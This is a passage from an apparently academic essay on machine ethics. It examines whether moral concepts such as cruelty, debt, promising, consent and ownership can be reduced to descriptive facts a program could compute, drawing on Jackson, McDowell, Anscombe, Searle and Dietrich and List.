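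Jackson does not expect anyone to write the list. According to *Necessarily Coextensive Predicates and Reduction*, a second part of his argument offers a method for finding which descriptive property each moral property is. The method starts from folk morality, roughly the moral opinions people share. It replaces the moral words in those opinions with blanks and looks for the descriptive properties that make the opinions true when they fill the blanks. Williamson replies that if folk morality is undemanding enough for some set of properties to fit it, several sets may fit. For example, if people agree only that killing is usually wrong and that promises usually matter, a utilitarian's definition of "wrong" and a Kantian's might both fit, although the two definitions differ on whether the act in Footbridge is wrong.

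### Shapelessness

John McDowell argued in 1981 that supervenience does not guarantee a usable pattern. Someone could have a long list of cruel acts, all described in neutral terms, and still be unable to tell whether a new act belongs on it. They might have to understand what cruelty is before they could see what the acts have in common. Philosophers call such a concept *shapeless* at the descriptive level.

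Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, distinguishes two versions of this claim. On the weaker version, the meaning of a moral word does not include a descriptive pattern. Utilitarians can accept this, because they can say that we learn from moral inquiry, not from the meaning of "wrong", that all wrong acts fail to maximise happiness. On the stronger version, no such pattern exists. Väyrynen knows of no direct argument for the stronger version. He also argues that shapelessness would not be peculiar to evaluative words. Pains in humans and octopuses may share no physical feature that distinguishes them from everything else, and few people would conclude that "pain" is an evaluative word.

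Jonathan Dancy and other particularists doubt that morality consists of principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, the strongest defensible version of their view is that principles are "at best crutches" that a morally sensitive person would not need. Particularists also hold that the same feature can count in favour of one act and not another. For example, keeping a promise may not be right at all if the promise was to do something immoral (Tsu 2012, *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*).

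Tsu also presents an argument based on Wittgenstein's remarks about games. Chess may share one feature with poker, poker another with tennis, and tennis a third with solo juggling, but no feature is common to all four. If moral concepts work this way, wrong acts may have nothing in common except being wrong.

Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith reply in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that the four games do have something in common, namely that each has the first, second or third feature. Their more important argument starts from the fact that people learn the word "wrong" from a limited number of examples and can then apply it to new cases. Jackson, Pettit and Smith think the best explanation is that people have picked up a pattern, even if nobody can state it.

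Jay Garfield objects that a very complex pattern would be too hard to learn, while a simple one would be easy to state, and nobody has stated one. But a pattern can evidently be learnable without being easy to put into words, since people learn to recognise faces without being able to say how they do it, and programs can learn to recognise them too.

For a program, the argument from learning matters more than whether wrong acts recognisably resemble each other. If finite brains produce moral judgements, some finite procedure may reproduce them, however untidy it is. A concept could therefore lack a shape in McDowell's sense and still be computable. But the procedure would also reproduce people's mistakes. In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) recall Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from people on Twitter and began to post racist and misogynistic messages.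 They argue that a system trained on human judgements needs independently justified principles, because otherwise it has no basis for deciding which judgements to learn from.

### Splitting thick concepts

"Cruel" is hard to divide into a factual part, which a program could compute, and a separate evaluation. Suppose the factual part is "deliberately causes pain". A physiotherapist who presses on an injured joint to find out where it hurts meets this condition but is not cruel. Adding "for no good reason" excludes her, but deciding whether a reason is good requires evaluation. Adding "and wants the victim to suffer" instead keeps the definition factual, but wrongly excludes a boy who pulls the wings off flies without thinking about what they feel.

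Some philosophers think that every attempt will fail in one of these ways, because such concepts are *irreducibly* thick. Roberts (2011) argues in *Shapelessness and the Thick* that this position commits them to the shapelessness of evaluative concepts, and therefore to particularism, so the position is only as secure as those controversial claims. A modeller can reduce the risk of failure by leaving out the word "cruel" and recording the pain, the agent's purpose and the other options separately. If the concept is irreducibly thick, no finite rule for combining these facts will pick out exactly the cruel acts, but a moral principle could still refer to the facts directly.

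### The grocer and the potatoes

Promises, debts and property depend on human institutions, so it is less obvious that they belong in a purely factual description. In *On Brute Facts*, Anscombe (1958) imagines a customer who orders potatoes from a grocer. The grocer delivers them and sends a bill. The customer then argues, in the style of David Hume, that these are facts about what *is* the case, and that the grocer cannot infer from them that the customer *owes* him money.

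Anscombe answers that the debt consists only in the order, the delivery and the bill, in a society that has the institution of buying and selling. The institution is the background to the claim that the customer owes money, but is not part of its meaning.

She calls the underlying facts *brute relative to* the debt. A fact can be brute relative to one description and not to another:

| Fact | Brute relative to |
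|---|---|
| The grocer brought potatoes to the house and left them there | the grocer supplied the customer with potatoes |
| The grocer supplied the customer with potatoes | the customer owes the grocer money |
| The customer owes the grocer money | the customer is solvent |

Anscombe argues against the idea that "owes" adds something non-factual to the order, the delivery and the bill. By the same reasoning, "supplied" would add something non-factual to "brought and left", which nobody believes. Supplying does take more than bringing and leaving. If the grocer had arranged for a stranger to take the potatoes away again soon afterwards, he would not have supplied them, even though he had brought them to the house and left them there.

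The underlying facts establish the debt only in normal circumstances. If the order, delivery and bill were part of an amateur film, the customer may owe nothing, even if he later eats the potatoes. Anscombe argues that no list of such exceptions could be complete, because one can always imagine a further circumstance that changes the significance of the last one. For example, the actors might have agreed to pay for any props they ate.

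A program can handle this with a default rule: if someone ordered goods, received them and got a bill, conclude that they owe the money unless the description contains an exception. People seem to reason the same way, since Anscombe remarks that there is ordinarily no need to look for special circumstances. The conclusion is provisional, and it will be wrong if the description leaves out the film. The rule must also specify which circumstances are exceptions. For example, a customer who loses everything and goes to prison still owes the money, even though he cannot pay.

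Anscombe's argument supports the view that a program with enough information about the institution can classify the customer as a debtor from facts alone. That classification doesn't settle whether he would act wrongly by spending his last money on medicine for his child instead of paying the debt.

### Searle's derivation

Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, tries to get from a fact to an "ought" in five statements:

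1. Jones said to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars".
2. In saying this, Jones made Smith a promise.
3. By promising, Jones took on an obligation to hand over the money.
4. Jones now has that obligation.
5. Jones ought to pay.

To get from 1 to 2, Searle adds that anyone who says these words under certain conditions makes a promise, and that the conditions held. For example, both men were conscious and spoke English, and Jones was serious, not hypnotised and not acting in a play. Statement 3 follows from 2 because promising is by definition placing oneself under an obligation. The last two steps need the qualification "other things being equal", because something may cancel or outweigh the obligation. Searle says that none of these additions is a moral premise.

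One objection is that the derivation relies on an unstated moral principle that people ought to keep their promises. Searle replies that this principle is true by definition, since a promise creates an obligation and an obligation is something one ought to fulfil. He thinks people miss this because they confuse the question of whether one ought to keep promises with the question of whether to have the institution of promising at all.

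The qualification causes more trouble. Searle says it holds, with no evaluation necessary, unless someone can actually give a reason why Jones should not pay. But suppose Smith will use the money to buy a knife and attack his brother. Searle accepts that such cases typically call for an evaluation. A program would have to recognise that the planned attack is a reason against paying while the colour of Smith's coat is not, and it could not get this from the facts about promising. Searle suggests moving the qualification into the conclusion, so that Jones ought to pay *other things being equal*. This avoids the problem, but the derivation no longer settles what Jones ought to do.

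Another objection is that the conclusion holds only according to the rules of promising. An anthropologist could make all five statements and mean only that, according to these people, Jones ought to pay. Searle accepts that someone could read them this way, but says the derivation is also valid when the statements have their ordinary meaning.

This reply does not explain why some institutions create real obligations and others do not. By the code of honour in a society that practises duelling, a man who accepts a challenge places himself under an obligation to fight. If the derivation works for promises because of how the institution of promising defines its terms, a similar one should work for duels. Defenders of Searle could say that other things are not equal, because duels kill people, but that is a moral judgement about the institution.

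Tsohatzidis (2020), in *Searle's derivation of promissory obligation*, argues that Searle's later work undermines the starting point too. Searle came to hold that all institutional facts involve rights and obligations, and that facts about language are institutional. The fact that Jones uttered an English sentence is then partly about rights and obligations, so the first statement is evaluative by Searle's own standards. This objection applies only to someone who accepts Searle's later theory. Tsohatzidis also argues that promises do not always create obligations. If so, the derivation would fail at its third statement, whether we call the premises descriptive or evaluative.

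A program can work out from Searle's facts that Jones made a promise and that the rules of promising require him to pay. To conclude that not paying would be wrong, it also needs a premise about the authority of those rules and what can outweigh them.

### Valid consent

Searle does not mention threats in his conditions for promising, although he leaves the list open. If Jones promises five dollars to a mugger who is holding a knife to his throat, most people would say that Jones owes nothing. Consent raises the same problem, because people usually regard it as valid only if the person is competent to give it, understands enough about what they are agreeing to, and agrees freely.

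A doctor can test how well a patient understands an operation without making a moral judgement. But someone has to set the standard for how well the patient needs to understand it, and that standard may be higher for brain surgery than for a vaccination. The law often uses a fixed age instead, which is easy for a program to check but treats a mature 15-year-old and an immature one alike.

Deception can easily be defined factually, as intentionally causing someone to believe something that the deceiver thinks is false. Deciding when a false belief invalidates consent is harder. A program could correct the belief in its model and check whether the person would still agree. Suppose that a man sells a car without mentioning that the brakes are faulty, and the buyer does not mention that he would have paid $500 more. Each would have refused the deal if he had known what the other knew, so the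 test by itself does not distinguish between the two silences. Most people would say that only the seller's silence invalidates the other's consent, because sellers should disclose dangerous faults and buyers need not disclose how much they would pay.

**Coercion.** A threat makes someone worse off if they refuse, while an offer makes them better off if they accept. Both need a default for comparison, as harm does. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and proposes not to beat him tomorrow if he does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to treat the slave.

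A factual default might be what would have happened if the person making the proposal had never existed. This makes the slave owner's proposal a threat, which seems right. But suppose an employee would have had no job if her manager had never existed, and he tells her that he will dismiss her unless she sleeps with him. By this default, refusing leaves her no worse off, so the proposal is not a threat. Using her present situation as the default gives the right answer here, but it gives the wrong one for the slave, whose present situation includes the beatings.

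Coercion and deception can be stated factually, but only after someone has chosen a default or decided what people must disclose. A program can at least record what each person said and believed, who caused any false belief, and what would have followed from each answer. A separate rule can then determine whether the consent was valid.

Some formalisms appear to deal with consent but do not use it. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* contrasts someone who murders Jan with a knife with a surgeon who cuts into her to save her life. In the second case Jan is a willing patient, and the logic FULL permits the cut because cutting patients would still save lives if every surgeon did it. That would also be true if Jan had refused the operation, so the verdict depends on the surgeon's purpose and not on Jan's consent.

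### Property, roles and history

A description of the present moment may not show who owns what. Suppose two women are riding identical bicycles, one bought from a shop and the other bought unknowingly from a thief. The description could be the same for both, although only the first woman owns her bicycle. To establish ownership, a program would have to trace each bicycle through its previous owners and check that each one agreed to part with it, so it would again need the conditions for valid consent.

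The chain of ownership goes back to whoever first acquired the land or the metal. A program can look up what the law said about that acquisition, but the law may be unjust, as in the case of the wife's ventilator. Two modellers could agree on every event in the history of a plot of land and still disagree about who owns it, because only one of them thinks that farming unowned land makes the farmer its owner.

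Roles also depend on earlier events. If the strong swimmer on the shore is a lifeguard on duty, her contract and the rota establish this, and most people think her role makes her failure to help worse. It is less clear which facts give a man a father's duties. He may be the biological father, have signed the birth certificate, or have raised the child for years, but not always all three. A program can record all these facts, but someone has to decide which of them gives him the duties.

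### Variables, events and omissions from the model

Jackson, Pettit and Smith describe how a judgement can change as we learn more facts. We learn that someone broke a promise, and think it was wrong. We then learn that breaking it was necessary to save a life, and think it was right. Then we learn that many more people died as a result, and return to the first judgement. A program given only the fact of the broken promise would have reached the same verdict as one given all three facts. Agreement with people's verdicts is therefore poor evidence that a description is complete.

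The way a modeller divides up events can also change the result, as it did when the collision and the death in Loop had separate variables. Suppose a man puts poison in his aunt's tea on ten days, and any six doses would kill her but five would not. If each dose is a separate event, none is a but-for cause of her death, because the other nine would still have killed her, but the whole course of poisoning is a but-for cause if it is treated as one event. Halpern's 2015 definition does better with the separate doses. Removing any five would have saved her, so it counts each group of five as a cause and each dose as part of a cause.

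Descriptions of people raise the same difficulty. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* mentions Oedipus, who knew that he was marrying the queen but not that she was his mother. A program needs both descriptions of her and a record of which one he had in mind, because "the queen" explains what he intended and "his mother" explains why the marriage was a catastrophe.

Supervenience provides a way to look for missing facts. If two cases have the same description in the model but the modeller judges them differently, either one of the judgements is mistaken or the description lacks something. Loop and Footbridge have identical causal equations, so they are such a pair for anyone who judges them differently. This test can show that a description is incomplete, but it cannot prove it complete, because the next case may depend on something that nobody has thought to record.

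### Reasons structures

The previous test finds missing facts but does not identify which of the recorded facts matter. In *What Matters and How it Matters*, Dietrich and List (2017) represent a moral theory by a *reasons structure*, which consists of a function *N* and a *weighing relation*, ⊵. The function specifies which properties are relevant in each situation, and the weighing relation specifies which sets of properties outweigh which others.

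Let *K* be a situation in which someone has to choose, and [*K*] the set of available options. *N*(*x*, *K*) is the set of relevant properties that option *x* has in *K*. The permissible options are:

*R*(*K*) = {*x* in [*K*] : *N*(*x*, *K*) ⊵ *N*(*y*, *K*) for every *y* in [*K*]}

In words, an option is permissible if its relevant properties outweigh or tie with those of every available option.

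Dietrich and List use an example from Amartya Sen about politeness. A guest may take any piece of cake except the biggest. She may take the medium or the small piece when there is also a big one, but only the small piece when there are just those two. No single ranking of the three pieces gives both results, because the medium piece would have to tie with the small one in the first situation and rank below it in the second. A reasons structure can give both with a single relevant property, "is the biggest piece on offer", where having no relevant property outweighs having this one.

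Being the biggest on offer is a *relational* property, because it depends on both the option and the situation. Entitlements work in the same way. Suppose a planner must choose between two distributions of well-being among three people:

| | Option A: 10, 1, 1 | Option B: 4, 4, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total well-being | 12 | 11 |
| Entitlements satisfied if each person is entitled to 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Entitlements satisfied if they are entitled to 10, 1 and 1 | 3 | 2 |

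A utilitarian chooses A whatever the entitlements are. Someone who aims to satisfy as many people's entitlements as possible chooses B in the first situation and A in the second. The utilitarian can choose from a description of the outcomes alone, but the other person also needs to know the entitlements.

The framework can also represent some of what particularists say, since *N* may make different properties relevant in different situations. Keeping a promise could be relevant in most situations but not where someone obtained the promise by fraud. Dietrich and List add the restriction that if two situations have all the same properties, the same properties must be relevant in both. This resembles supervenience, applied to relevance instead of rightness.

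A reasons structure is easy to find if any property is allowed. A theory could rank "being option *x* in situation *K*" above "being option *y* in situation *K*", and so on for every choice. This reproduces the verdicts without explaining them, much as Jackson's endless list does. Dietrich and List therefore allow a theorist to exclude far-fetched properties from the start, but deciding which properties could never matter is partly a moral judgement.

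Verdicts alone do not reveal which properties are relevant either. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz illustrates this problem with an example about preferences. Someone prefers coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste. If the coffee always comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones, her choices are also consistent with caring only about the colour. Serving coffee in a blue cup would show which explanation is right. Similarly, a program that learns from moral verdicts may pick the wrong property unless its examples separate properties that usually occur together.

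In this framework, working out that an option breaks a promise or uses someone as a means is classification, because it consists of finding the option's properties. Concluding that the option is wrong also requires *N* and the weighing relation. Kim and colleagues make a similar division. In their system, an ethical principle implies a "test proposition" for each plan of action, and observation settles whether the proposition is true. For Hooker and Kim's ambulance driver, the proposition might be that the siren would still get her to her meeting on time if every driver with the same reason used one. Traffic data could show whether this is true, but not that she ought to follow the principle.

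### What must be represented

In the table, "available" means that a modeller can apply an existing descriptive account after choosing the variables. "Disputed" means that descriptive accounts exist but conflict on important cases or depend on a contested default. "Missing" means that every account discussed so far relies on a moral judgement at that point.

| Item | Facts to record | Descriptive account | What the facts leave open |
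|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | whether a system adapts its behaviour to the effects of its actions | available | who is morally responsible |
| Options | abilities, opportunities, and which options the agent considered | available | which options the agent should have considered |
| Causes | what depends on what, and what actually happened | available for most acts, disputed for omissions | whose omissions count |
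| Beliefs | what the agent expected, and on what evidence | available | whether a mistake was the agent's fault |
| Goals | what the agent wanted, and what the plan needed | available for goals, disputed for closely connected effects | whether an intended harm can be justified |
| Well-being | pleasure, pain, health and preferences | disputed | which of these make a life go better, and the default for harm |
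| Moral status | sentience, rationality and relations to others | available for the capacities, missing for the status | which capacities make a being count |
| Consent | words, understanding, false beliefs, and the results of refusing | disputed | the standard for competence, what people must disclose, and the default for threats |
| Entitlements | promises, contracts, legal titles and roles | available relative to an institution's rules, missing for just entitlements | which institutions have moral authority |
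| History | earlier transfers, injuries, agreements and wrongs | available where records survive | how far back to go, and which events still matter |
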